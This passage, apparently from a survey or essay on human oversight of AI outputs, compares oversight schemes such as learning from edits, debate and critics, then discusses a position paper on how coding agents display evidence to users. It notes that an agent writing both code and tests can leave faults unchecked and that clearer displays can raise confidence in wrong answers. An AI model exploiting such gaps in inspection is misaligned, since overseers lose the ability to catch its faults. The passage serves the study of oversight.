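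| Demonstrations | No | Outputs that people can't produce themselves |
| Learning from users' edits | Yes | The labour of repair, though verdicts can replace some edits |
| Critique and revision | Partly | Collateral changes, though choosing among several attempts avoids them |
| Step labels | No | Outputs without steps that people can recognise |
| Critics for human judges | No | False alarms, and critics that make poor use of pictures |
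| Debate | No | Evidence that the judge can't verify |
| Article 14 | Only for reversal | Effects that nobody can undo |

Learning from edits therefore depends on editing being easy, and revision partly does. For most of the other schemes, inspection is the more serious problem. A method that needs no editing can still fail if people don't have time to look at the outputs, or if the evidence they see is misleading.

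The timing of human judgement also matters. During training, the model can learn from a bad output, and a simulated robot can drop a beaker without breaking anything. Once the system is in use, a person has to judge an output before it causes harm. A training method that works well for robots may therefore provide no way to correct a robot at work.

### Showing people evidence they can judge

If inspection is the main problem, what people get to see matters. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that coding agents should fit the form of the evidence to the task and the user. For a data-processing program, the agent might briefly summarize the main steps, including how it handled missing values. For a web page, it should show the page itself so the user can judge the design at a glance.

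Tests may not always reduce the user's work. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user also has to check whether the tests cover what they wanted. Someone who can't program may not be able to do that, but they can see when a button is in the wrong place.

The same idea could apply to other modalities. A video checker could play the suspicious three seconds with a little footage before and after. The charity's agent could show the names in one spreadsheet but not the other, which would help the manager more than a summary of every click.

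The proposal is a position paper and doesn't test these displays. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how often people's verdicts match the correct ones. This is a sensible measure of accuracy, but it leaves out time, so a display that doubled the time per output could score well while halving coverage. They do ask how much effort a judgement takes and how much information users can handle before their judgement suffers.

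A preview makes a web page's visible faults easier to find, but a page that looks right can still send customers' data to the wrong address, so someone also has to check what the page does. In the Magentic-UI studies, a clearer display left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A fair test of a display would therefore include faults that the display doesn't show, and measure how many people approve the output anyway.
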